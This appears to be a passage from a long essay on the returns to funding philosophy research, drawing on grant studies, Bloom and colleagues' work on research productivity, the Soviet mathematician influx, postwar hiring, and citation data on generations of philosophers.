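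Funders also have to choose between general theory and applied work. Philanthropists who support ethics with a practical aim tend to prefer specific problems, such as the moral status of AI systems or the weight to give to animals' interests. General moral theory may be worth funding too, because a person's theory affects which problems seem important at all, and a more persuasive account of why people should help strangers could influence many decisions at once. The opposing view is that no new argument for utilitarianism is likely to change policymakers' minds. Policymakers do face many hard questions about how existing rules and decision tools should take everyone's interests into account, and few philosophers work on these. Applied work is the better choice for a funder who wants ideas used within a few years. Theorists have to persuade other philosophers before they can influence anyone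 else, while someone who works on an existing rule already has an audience that needs an answer.

### What grants do for the people who win them

A researcher who publishes a lot after winning a grant might have done so anyway. Economists account for this by comparing applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison for the US National Institutes of Health in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). A standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The effect was probably so small partly because researchers who lost often found money elsewhere.

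Jacob and Lefgren also studied the agency's awards to postdoctoral researchers. Winning again led to about one extra publication in five years, but these researchers had published less to begin with, so the increase was about 20%. Ashish Arora and Alfonso Gambardella, who examined economists' applications to the US National Science Foundation in the late 1980s, likewise found that grants made the most difference early in a career. Economics is the closer comparison to philosophy, since most economists need no laboratory.

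A philosopher who loses a grant competition is less likely to have another funder to turn to. A professor will usually teach as normal for another year and do the research more slowly, but a recent graduate may have to give up research altogether. Together with the findings on early careers, this suggests funding postdocs and first jobs before giving more to established professors. However, all of these studies count publications, and none measures whether the extra papers contained new ideas.

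### The price of doubling American philosophy

At an assumed cost of $150,000 a post, including benefits and overheads, a funder could double the number of philosophers in American departments, currently 8,620, for about $1.3 billion a year. Paying for this permanently would take an endowment of $26 billion at a 5% payout or $32 billion at 4%, equal to about 345 to 430 Miller gifts. Most of that money would pay for teaching. Doubling only the time spent on research would take 2,000 posts without teaching duties and cost less than a quarter as much.

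| What doubles | New posts | Cost a year | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty | 8,620 | $1.3 billion | $26–32 billion |
| Tenured and tenure-track faculty | 5,710 | $0.86 billion | $17–21 billion |
| Research time only | 2,000 | $0.3 billion | $6–7.5 billion |

The larger programmes would also run out of people to hire. To double the whole faculty, universities would need nearly 6,000 more people even after hiring all of the roughly 2,700 recent graduates who want a permanent academic job. At about 415 new doctorates a year, filling those posts would take 14 years, even if every new graduate joined the expansion instead of replacing a retiring professor. Long before that, universities would be bidding against one another for the same candidates, and more of the money would go to higher salaries.

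## Do ideas get harder to find as more people look?

Doubling the research time in philosophy would double the number of new ideas only if the added time were as productive as the existing time. There are several reasons to expect less. People working at the same time may pursue the same ideas, the field may have to hire weaker researchers, and earlier generations may already have found the easiest ideas. Economists have studied these losses in technology, farming and medicine, where they can count the results.

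### Eighteen times as many researchers

Many theories of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption and rejected it. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

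"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of college-educated men. If that average is $100,000, a company that spends $100 million on research counts as having 1,000 "effective" researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. From 1971 on, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady 35% a year. For their 2017 working paper of the same title, they added up the research spending of about 40 makers of chips and chip-making equipment. By 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 for the same doubling. The figure depends on how much of the research at firms with other products counts as chip research, but their lowest industry-wide estimate is still an eightfold increase.

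They found a similar pattern in most other cases:

| Case | Period | Research effort, change per year | Result per unit of effort, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | +6.8% | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | +7.8% | −9.9% |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | +6.0% | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | +7.1% | −7.2% |
| Productivity of the US economy | since the 1930s | +4.3% | −5.1% |

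Research effort on breeding better corn seed rose 23-fold in forty years. Yields kept rising, but more slowly, so research productivity fell 52-fold. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort rose fivefold and productivity fell twelvefold. But by that broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of publications on clinical trials. That number rose 24-fold, while the years of life saved showed no clear trend.

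### The equation, with and without duplication

In symbols, Bloom and colleagues start from this equation:

Ȧ/A = α × S

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Ȧ is how much A rises in a year, so Ȧ/A is the yearly growth rate. S is the number of effective researchers, and α is research productivity. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises A by a fixed percentage, so Ȧ/A also stands for the number of new ideas.

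The duplication effect enters as an exponent on S:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ

λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, no effort is lost and doubling the researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, and if λ is 0.5, by only about 1.41.

Nobody has established the right value. Bloom and colleagues mostly use 1, and they still find a downward trend when they repeat their main calculations with 0.75. They expect duplication to be a bigger problem when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. The economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, since researchers can also help one another.

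Duplication depends on how many people are working now, but using up the easy ideas has a lasting effect. A more general equation separates the two:

Ȧ = χ × A^φ × S^λ

Here χ (chi) is a constant, and φ (phi) describes how the ideas already found affect the search for new ones. If φ is above 0, earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, as a new system of logic may help later logicians. If φ is below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) lists values from other economists that range from −19 to 0.88. Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole American economy imply a value of about −2.1.

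The effect of a permanent expansion depends heavily on this exponent. If the number of researchers doubles for good, A eventually ends up 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times as high as it would have been. With φ at −2.1 and no duplication (λ = 1), that is only 25% higher. The extra researchers speed up discovery at first, but the field then reaches the harder ideas sooner.

### Is a constant percentage the right test?

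In *Should-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong accepted that research was getting harder by this measure but asked why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. He did not develop the objection, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose ten researchers each discover one theorem a year. Together they add 10% a year when the field has 100 theorems, but only 1% when it has 1,000. By the percentage measure, their productivity has fallen tenfold, although each of them still finds one theorem a year. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

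The medical cases partly answer DeLong, because there Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life instead of percentages, and output per researcher still fell. The drug figures also give a rough elasticity. Research effort grew by 6.0% a year and approvals per unit of effort fell by 3.5%, so approvals grew by about 2.5% a year. If more research caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 0.4, the top of the range that Dugoua and colleagues found for energy research. But the result depends heavily on the end date. Approvals were unusually high in 2014, and a calculation that stopped in 2007 would show no growth.

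Philosophers' results are more like drugs or theorems than like chip density, because nobody expects the number of good distinctions to grow by a constant percentage each year. So the 18-fold figure for chips is a poor guide to what an extra philosopher would add, and the evidence from drugs is somewhat better.

### Harder ideas do not mean that progress stops

*Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, argues that many readers have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from Bloom and colleagues. It traces the argument to the economist Paul Romer, whose 1990 model made growth proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had increased about fivefold between 1950 and 1987 without a comparable rise in growth. He therefore added the exponent φ. In his version, ideas can become steadily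 harder to find while growth continues, as long as the number of researchers keeps increasing.

The long-run growth rate in this model is λ × n/(1−φ), where n is the yearly growth in the number of researchers. If n is 1% and there is no duplication, technology grows by 2% a year when φ is 0.5, but by 0.33% when φ is −2. The number of American philosophers in tenure-line posts rose by only about 0.5% a year between 2012 and 2023. If philosophical ideas do become harder to find, that growth has been too slow to make up for it.

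### Perhaps the loss comes later

A newer study disputes that firms' researchers have become less productive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per unit of research rose, and a given percentage increase in research raised patents by at least as large a percentage as before. Firms that increased their patents still raised their productivity by about as much as they used to. But the growth that firms achieved apart from any change in their patents declined.

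Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may now seek patents for smaller advances. But if Fort and colleagues are right, slow economic growth is weak evidence that researchers are running out of ideas. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead be harder to sell. Philosophical ideas can also fail to catch on, so a lack of agreement or policy influence does not show that philosophers have few new ideas.

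### More researchers, less able on average

Research productivity may have fallen partly because the people who joined as research expanded were less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over that period, the number of researchers rose sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. On these figures, researchers' total ability rose by only about a fifth relative to the labour force (1.4/0.6 × 0.51 = 1.19).

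Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are weaker than average. Pay among researchers also became more unequal as more people went to college. They attribute most of the decline to this expansion of higher education.

They also think Bloom and colleagues' correction for ability does not work. Dividing research spending by average pay is supposed to give less weight to less able researchers, because employers pay them less. But if ability falls across the whole group, average pay falls with it, and the result is just the number of researchers.

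In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents. After adjusting for patent year, they find that early patents by people who started in the 2010s received about 40% fewer citations from other inventors than early patents by people who started in the 1980s. They acknowledge that this need not mean lower ability, since newer inventors may, for example, have more to learn before they can contribute.

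Unlike duplication, this loss depends on the share of people who do research, so it stops growing when the share stops rising. If the population and the number of researchers both doubled, average ability could stay the same. Any rapid expansion of philosophy would lower average ability, because it would draw more researchers from the same population.

How much less the additional hires' work would be worth depends, like the value of the extra posts at Johns Hopkins, on how well universities predict the quality of candidates' later work. Suppose again that they hire the top 40% and that the correlation is 0.3. Suppose also that the value of work is very unequal, so that someone one standard deviation better produces work worth 2.7 times as much. If universities doubled their hiring to 80% of candidates, the additional hires' work would be worth about two thirds as much, on average, as that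 of the original hires. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be worth a third as much.

These losses come on top of those from duplication. If the newcomers are two thirds as productive, doubling the number of philosophers raises the effective number by about 68%. New ideas then increase by 48% if λ is 0.75, and by 30% if it is 0.5. These inputs are all guesses, but they show how doubling the number of philosophers could increase new ideas by less than half, even if philosophers weren't running out of things to discover.

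Duplication may also be less wasteful in philosophy than in industry. A second company that invents the same drug adds little, but when two philosophers independently find the same flaw in an argument, their agreement is some evidence that the flaw is real. Such evidence is useful in a field without experiments.

### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

All these estimates rely on past results. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in essays for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, instead considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture, and assumes they can't say even roughly how much work the solution will take.

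Suppose a problem will yield once people have spent a certain amount of effort on it, and not before. Call the lowest plausible amount x and the highest y. If every order of magnitude between them is equally likely, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is:

chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

For example, suppose that a philosophical problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 philosopher-years. The chance of solving it within 100 philosopher-years is log(10)/log(1,000), or one in three. Within 1,000 it is two in three. The first 90 philosopher-years after the minimum raise the chance of a solution as much as the next 900. Every doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points, which is why economists call such returns logarithmic.

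People also learn how hard a problem is by failing to solve it. If they have spent 1,000 philosopher-years without success, the problem must take between 1,000 and 10,000, and the next doubling has a 30% chance of solving it. The chance is that high only because of the assumption that 10,000 will certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt also describes a distribution with no upper limit, in which the next doubling has the same chance of success however many earlier doublings have failed. Both versions assume that the problem is solvable, but he notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

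Whole fields can show the same pattern. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many problems that vary widely in difficulty, where a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it. If about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of effort as take 100 to 1,000, researchers who start with the easiest will need roughly ten times as much effort to get the same total benefit from the second group.

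Cotton-Barratt also tried a less favourable strategy, in which researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them equally. In his model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, they solve 16 with 200 units of effort, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. Returns diminish a little more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts, because each solved problem frees effort for the rest. He suspects this slower decline is an artefact of the model, since real fields usually gain new questions as people work on them.

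The rule fails in several situations:

- A problem may include a large amount of routine work. If that part takes 1,000 units, the first 999 achieve nothing.
- People may know a slow method that is sure to work, so the chance of success jumps when they can afford it.
- One discovery may be worth far more than all the others, in which case progress comes in a single leap.
- A field may be very young or nearly finished, with few problems at one end of the range.

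Logarithmic returns depend on the total effort ever spent on a problem, so even if a funder doubled the yearly budget of a field with a long history, the field's total effort would still take a long time to double.

### Can better reasoning beat the logarithm?

The returns to extra thought depend on how people use it, and they need not be logarithmic. Suppose that many philosophers work on a problem separately and everyone adopts the best attempt. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best one improves even more slowly than logarithmically as the number of attempts grows. The best of 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 only about 2.75.

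More attempts help much more if a few are far better than the rest. For some very unequal distributions, doubling the number of attempts makes the best one 41% better on average. To recognize it, though, the community still has to read all the attempts and agree on which is best.

Reasoning can also improve by building on earlier reasoning. A philosopher who starts from somebody else's good argument needn't search for it again, and one who can tell which approaches are hopeless can skip most of them. A research group that shares drafts every week may therefore do better than the same number of people working alone. But some steps have to happen in order. Ten philosophers can examine ten objections to a theory at once, but only after someone has written the theory. More money therefore speeds up work that people can do in parallel much more than it speeds up a series of discoveries that each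 depend on the last.

### What changes in philosophy

Philosophy has no measure of progress comparable to a transistor count, so nobody can check whether its research productivity has fallen 18-fold, twofold or not at all. This makes the expected return on extra effort less certain, but not necessarily lower.

Philosophy may also lose its successes to other disciplines. Much of physics and psychology was once part of philosophy, and became separate as people developed reliable ways to answer their questions. If this happens generally, the questions left in philosophy are the ones that people have not managed to solve. The poor record on these questions understates what philosophers have achieved, since other disciplines now get some of the credit, but it is still a fair guide to the prospects of someone who joins an old debate. Founding a new discipline could be very valuable, but it would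 be rare, and people would not count it as progress in philosophy.

Some philosophical questions may have no answer that people can find. In the example of the problem that takes between 10 and 10,000 philosopher-years, suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of work will solve it. Each failure then makes that possibility more likely:

| Philosopher-years spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if the problem is solvable | The same chance, if it started with a 50% risk of being unsolvable |
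|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 15% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 9% |

After 5,000 philosopher-years without success, the chance that the problem is unsolvable has risen from 50% to 91%. Doubling the total effort would take another 5,000 philosopher-years and give a 9% chance of an answer. Work on such a problem can still remove errors and clarify the options, but a funder who wants an answer should expect very little from it.

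New questions improve the outlook, because nobody has yet found their easy results. Under the same assumptions, including the 50% risk, an extra philosopher-year has about a 0.7% chance of solving a problem that has already had 10 philosopher-years of work, and about a 0.01% chance if it has had 1,000, so the extra year is more than sixty times as likely to solve the newer problem. If a growing profession keeps opening questions as good as the old ones, the number of people working on each can stay the same and returns need not diminish.

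Economists have made the same suggestion about new products. Bloom and colleagues checked it against figures for the whole American economy, which include the benefits of new products, and found that research productivity had still fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. In philosophy, the suggestion also depends on whether the new questions matter. Doubling the number of people who study free will may produce many more questions, but if most concern details of replies to replies, each of those is worth less than the question that started the debate. A funder would do better to pay for early work on questions that recent events have made important, such as the moral status of AI systems, where a few dozen philosopher-years could still double the work done so far.

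## What happened when theoretical fields suddenly grew?

Two events come closer to a sudden expansion of philosophy than the growth of chip and drug research, which requires laboratories and expanded gradually over decades. After 1992, several hundred Soviet mathematicians joined an American profession that was adding almost no posts. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, American universities created a great many posts, including in philosophy. Economists call such events natural experiments. Since the growth had causes outside the field, its effects are easier to see than when a field attracts money because it is already doing well.

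### Soviet mathematicians arrive

For most of the Soviet period, the country's mathematicians had little contact with the West. In 1936 the authorities prosecuted the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues began to publish almost entirely in Russian. Officials opened letters from abroad, and anyone speaking at a foreign conference needed approval for the full text of their talk. Over the decades, Soviet mathematicians came to concentrate more on differential equations, and Americans more on statistics and operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

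The Soviet Union then collapsed, which few experts had expected. Americans who worked on differential equations suddenly had many new colleagues and competitors, while American statisticians had few. Borjas and Doran (2012) used this difference in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. For each of 29,392 American mathematicians, they measured how closely the person's topics before 1990 matched the Soviet pattern, then compared how output changed after 1992 for people with more and less overlap. The group with little overlap gives an idea of how the others' output would have changed without the influx.

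By their count, 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 made up only about 1.5% of the active mathematicians there, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times as many as the average American mathematician. In the ten fields where the Soviets had been strongest relative to the Americans, the newcomers' share of papers published in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 12%.

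### Losses for the people already there

The quarter of Americans whose topics overlapped most with Soviet work published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, a fifth fewer than expected from their earlier careers. In Borjas and Doran's main estimate, someone whose topics matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have lost 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the average American's output. A perfect match is an extreme case, since the correlation with Soviet topics ranged from about 0 to 0.63 among the ten most prolific Americans.

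The most exposed group also wrote 18% fewer papers that were among the most cited tenth for their year. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this loss but didn't gain either. Younger mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to change university if theirs hired an émigré, and mathematicians who left such universities usually went somewhere with a much weaker publication record. Others stopped publishing altogether, and a perfect match with Soviet topics raised the chance of this in any given year by about half, again mainly among people early in their careers.

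Many of the rest changed fields. *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) reports that before the influx, mathematicians who had written their dissertations in a field popular with the Soviets did 30 to 35% of their later work in other fields. Afterwards, they did about 50% of it elsewhere. New students also avoided the fields popular with the Soviets, whose share of American dissertations fell from 32% to 22% by 2007. If the new theorems had mainly made these fields more rewarding to work in, people should have moved towards them.

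### Did total output grow?

Borjas and Doran made two forecasts of what American mathematicians would have published without the influx. One covers the 1990s and extends each group's earlier publishing pattern. The other covers a longer period, uses data from all of it, and removes only the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet topics.

| Papers a year in the United States | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
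|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans already there | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by Soviet émigrés | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from forecast | −2% | +4% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés mostly filled the gap left by Americans who published less. The figures for the 1990s support that conclusion, but those for the longer period are less clear. The émigrés' papers came to only about 6% of the forecast for the longer period, so the total could not have risen by much more than that unless the émigrés also made Americans more productive. The estimated rise is 4%, give or take about 4 points, so there may have been almost no gain, or every émigré paper may have added to the total.

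Any shortfall from the forecast for the 1990s may not be due entirely to the influx, because federal funding for university research in mathematics also fell slightly in real terms during that decade. The comparison between more and less exposed Americans is therefore stronger evidence than the totals. It shows convincingly that the newcomers displaced some of the people they competed with, but it can't show how much the field as a whole gained.

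### Almost no new posts

Borjas and Doran's explanation is that the newcomers competed for resources whose supply hardly grew. Departments that trained PhD students employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990 and 6,147 in 1994, and the number fell in the 82 strongest departments. The chairman of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all of them refused. In the 1991–92 hiring season, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs, while 12% of people with new American doctorates in mathematics were unemployed.

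Journal space was limited too. Borjas and Doran compared 26 countries and found that exposed mathematicians lost most both where many émigrés settled and where local mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world. The second effect did not depend on emigration, because Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home could now submit papers to those journals. Borjas and Doran suggest that leading researchers' time to absorb new results is also limited.

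An expansion that adds posts would remove the competition for jobs. If foundations had paid for 336 new posts, universities could have hired the émigrés without displacing young Americans. The competition for journal pages and readers would have remained, so the gain might still have been less than proportional to the number of new people. The Soviet case is mainly a warning against training more philosophers without employing them. A funder who paid for 300 extra doctorates and no posts would probably get much the same result, especially since philosophy already has more trained people than jobs.

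### Gains from the same influx

Later studies of Soviet émigrés are more favourable, partly because they measure other things. In *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, Ganguli (2014) studied the wider migration of Russian scientists and engineers, nearly 10,000 of whom came to the United States in the 1990s. She paired papers that migrants had published in Soviet times with similar papers by people who did not move to the United States. After a scientist moved, American authors cited that person's old papers more than the matching ones. Most of the increase went to papers that were already highly cited. This shows that people carry ideas with them, even ideas published years earlier, but it does not show that the migration led to new discoveries.

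Some of what the émigrés brought would not appear in a count of papers, because the solution to a problem that has stumped people for years counts as one paper, the same as a routine result. Persi Diaconis, then a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

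Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, found that after 1990, teams in theoretical mathematics grew more in subfields where Soviet work was strong than where it was weak. Authors in the strong subfields also increased their citations of Soviet work more. Their explanation is that when there is more to know, people need partners who know different parts of it. Larger teams cannot account for the losses that Borjas and Doran found, because Borjas and Doran credited every co-author with a whole paper, which should have made paper counts rise as teams grew.

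The clearest gains are among inventors. De Rassenfosse and Pellegrino (2023), in *International Mobility of Inventors and Innovation*, found that American inventors patented more after inventors from the former Soviet Union arrived in the same city and technological field. According to a project summary from the Swiss Network for International Studies, the benefit appeared only in physics. In their 2014 review, Borjas and Doran mention the possibility that firms may be able to add jobs when good people become available, whereas American mathematics departments did not. They also note that after Jewish chemists fled Germany in the 1930s, American patenting grew faster in the chemical fields the refugees joined. American chemistry was mediocre at the time, whereas American mathematics was already among the best in the world when the Soviets came. By the same reasoning, a group of strong philosophers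 would add more to a young subfield such as the philosophy of AI than to one that already has many good people.

Another influx into mathematics produced little overall gain. When China let students go abroad, many took doctorates in America. *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (Borjas, Doran and Shen, 2015) found that Chinese-American advisers became more productive, but other advisers' losses almost exactly offset their gains.

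### Philosophy's boom years

When philosophy grew after the war, by contrast, the posts came first and universities had to find people to fill them. The best figures are American. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Age Effects on SEP Citation, Plus the Baby Boom Philosophy Bust*, reports that undergraduate enrolment rose from 2.4 million in 1949–50 to 3.6 million in 1959–60, 8.0 million in 1969–70 and 11.6 million in 1979–80. The G.I. Bill paid for veterans to study, a college degree became the usual route to a secure job, and then the large generation born after the war reached college age.

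A commenter on a later essay by Schwitzgebel quotes the writer Louis Menand as saying that American universities created more faculty posts in the 1960s than in all the years before. The number of doctorates awarded each year tripled in that decade. These figures cover all subjects, and philosophy may have grown more or less than the average. But philosophers who remember the period describe a job market so easy that some people got posts at famous universities after a single telephone call. Those conditions had ended by the late 1970s.

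### Which generation do philosophers cite?

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, measures philosophers' influence using the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a large online reference work written by specialists. He counts how many of its main entries list at least one work by each philosopher. In Schwitzgebel (2024), *The Not-So-Silent Generation in Philosophy*, David Lewis comes first with 307 entries, followed by W. V. O. Quine, Hilary Putnam, John Rawls and Saul Kripke.

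Of the 25 most cited philosophers on that list, 14 were born between 1928 and 1945 and only four during the baby boom of 1946 to 1964. Six were born earlier and one later. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who commented on the 2019 analysis, calculated that people born between 1939 and 1945 had about twice the impact of those born in the six years after the war. Because the American birth rate roughly doubled between the two periods, that ratio is about four times what he would have expected from the size of each group.

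The gap is much smaller further down the list. The 2019 analysis covers 295 philosophers and uses a longer period, 1920 to 1945, for the older generation. Dividing by the number of birth years allows for this:

| Born | In the top 50 | Per birth year | In the full 295 | Per birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1945 | 33 | 1.3 | 129 | 5.0 |
| 1946–1964 | 7 | 0.4 | 113 | 5.9 |

So the baby boomers produced plenty of philosophers whom specialists cite, but they lack philosophers whom nearly everyone cites. Given how many people were born in those years, a boomer's chance of making even the full list may still have been lower.

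Schwitzgebel's figures, like the rankings of departments, measure relative position. They suggest who benefited from the expansion but can't show how much it sped up philosophy. The expansion also wasn't the only way to produce influential philosophers, since Quine was in his fifties when the growth of the 1960s began, and Putnam and Rawls already had careers.

### Is it only a matter of age?

The older generation might lead only because its members are at the age when philosophers are cited most. Schwitzgebel first checked this by looking at the publication dates of works cited in the encyclopedia. These peaked from 2011 to 2013, when the youngest of that generation, born in 1945, were in their late sixties and Lewis, Bernard Williams and Robert Nozick had died. But he thinks this test may be misleading, because encyclopedia authors like to include recent work whether or not it turns out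 to matter.

A better test is to follow the same people over time. Between 2010 and 2024, the boomers' ranks fell by an average of about 9%, equivalent to dropping from 50th place to 55th. Their ranks should have improved if they were still approaching their peak. People born between 1928 and 1945 fell further, equivalent to dropping from 50th to 60th, and only those born after 1964 rose. The boomers were also already around the ages when philosophers tend to get the most attention, roughly 55 to 70.

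Age may therefore explain some of the gap, but it can't explain most of it. The number of boomers in the top 25 rose from two in 2010 to four in 2024, while the number born between 1928 and 1945 fell from 16 to 14. At that rate, the older generation would keep its lead for decades.

### Why did the boom generation not match it?

Schwitzgebel's main explanation is that rapid hiring gave young philosophers unusual opportunities. Those who got posts in the 1960s filled the journals with replies to one another and set the agenda while they were still young. When the boomers looked for work in the 1980s, they were overshadowed, in his view, by this earlier group, who held the senior posts and were far from retirement. Weatherson's impression of Britain fits this account. Britain had no lasting baby boom and no G.I. Bill, and he thinks it produced far fewer influential philosophers born during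 the war than America did.

If Schwitzgebel is right, a new expansion would again give the first people hired a great deal of influence, partly at the expense of those who came next. A funder who looked only at the first group would overestimate the benefit. Creating the same number of posts gradually would spread the opportunities more evenly, because the people hired would retire at different times. The growth would also need a new source of money. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in a comment that nearly half of young Americans already go to college and that the number of births has been falling, so student demand is unlikely to pay for it.

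A job shortage could explain why there are so few boomers at the top of the list, but it should also have left few of them among the 295, unless the shortage was mainly of posts at the most prominent universities. The evidence from political science is also mixed. In a discussion of Weatherson (2011), *Where are the baby boomer philosophers?*, the political theorist Jacob Levy made a rough count of the 20 most cited political scientists and found seven boomers. That is fewer than he would expect from the generation's size, but a much larger share than in philosophy, even though political science departments hired in the same years.

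Perhaps the early arrivals took the best open questions. Tom Hurka, a moral philosopher and a boomer, recalls a younger colleague asking why his generation wrote narrow books on equality or desert when Rawls and Nozick had covered whole fields. Part of his answer is that subjects develop this way. Someone reads what Rawls wrote about equality, notices a complication and writes about it. Others respond, and soon there is a large literature on different versions of egalitarianism. In the 1960s there were more topics on which a philosopher could make the first contribution. On this account, doubling the number of people working on equality today would add detail but would not produce another Rawls.

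Schwitzgebel also suggests that the older generation had a large task waiting for it, which was to work out a secular and scientific view of the world in detail. He wonders whether AI and new ways of altering the human body might give younger philosophers a task on that scale. Hurka doubts this account of the older generation because moral philosophy was much less committed to the scientific outlook, yet he suspects that the same generation dominates that field too, with Derek Parfit, Ronald Dworkin and T. M. Scanlon as well as Williams and Nozick.

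A third possibility is that later philosophers did as much good work but divided it among more people. Philosophers of biology now have to know a lot of biology, and philosophers in other areas may be unable to follow their work. Many people then become well known within one specialism and few outside it, which roughly matches the list of 295. The philosopher Jonathan Birch sees an advantage in this, since students no longer feel they must engage with two or three great names to be taken seriously. If so, a new expansion would produce many useful contributions but hardly any famous philosophers, and a funder hoping for a famous breakthrough would be disappointed even if the field was solving more problems than before.

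Finally, the method of counting may favour earlier philosophers. An entry counts once however often it cites someone, so a philosopher who made small contributions to 50 topics can outrank one who made great contributions to 20. A book that started a debate also tends to appear in entries on everything that grew out of it. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* appears in 115 entries and Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* in 88. Schwitzgebel replies that the leading philosophers of every generation have worked in several areas, and he doubts that a modest decline in breadth could explain so large a difference. But to the extent that the method favours early work, people hired in a new expansion would rank low for a long time however good they were, and a funder who judged the programme by citations after ten years could easily conclude that it had failed when it had succeeded.

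## How many positions can a field attend to at once?

The number of positions that everyone in a field knows may not grow as the field does. This is one possible reason why philosophers who came after the hiring boom of the 1960s rarely became as prominent as those hired during it. The sociologist Randall Collins argues in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998) that a community of thinkers has a limited "attention space", with room for only a handful of rival positions at a time. His book covers philosophical networks in Europe, the Islamic world, India, China and Japan over some 2,500 years. If he is right, a funder could double the number of philosophers without adding a single position that most of them discuss.

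### Teachers, pupils and opponents

Collins (2002) writes in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* that the major philosophers of one generation have typically studied with those of the generation before. A pupil who only repeated the teacher's ideas would never become known independently. Studying in person gives pupils a sense of which questions are open and the ambition to be at the centre of the argument, which Collins calls emotional energy.

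They also need contact with opponents, because a position takes its shape from the positions it opposes. In the 1930s the logical positivists and the existentialists each considered the other's kind of philosophy the most meaningless. Yet Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, and Martin Heidegger, whose work inspired existentialism, came from the same network of teachers.

A recent study of 22 disciplines, reported in Times Higher Education's *Junior researchers ‘cited more if PhD supervisor is well known’*, fits this picture. Well-cited supervisors tended to have well-cited students, and the pattern was strongest in philosophy, mathematics and linguistics. But famous supervisors can also choose the most promising students, so the study doesn't show how much their teaching contributes.

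In Collins's account, philosophers win attention by giving one another something to argue about. Someone who only settles a question gets less attention than someone who opens up new work. A funder who wants answers therefore has a reason to distrust fame as a measure of success, regardless of how many people can be famous at once.

### Why three to six?

Collins finds that any period that produces new philosophy has between three and six schools that last more than a generation or two. He calls this limit the law of small numbers.

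The lower limit follows from his view of creativity. A single dominant school has nobody to argue with, and its members end up preserving an orthodoxy. Two schools can argue, but a third soon joins in, either trying to reconcile them or rejecting both.

The upper limit comes from recruitment. A school needs able students to carry it on, and students are drawn to arguments that people are already having. When more than about six schools compete, some find no successors and die out. Collins takes the number six from history and does not derive it, but a large number of positions is hard to follow because the pairs of opponents increase faster than the positions. Three positions make three pairs, six make 15, and ten make 45.

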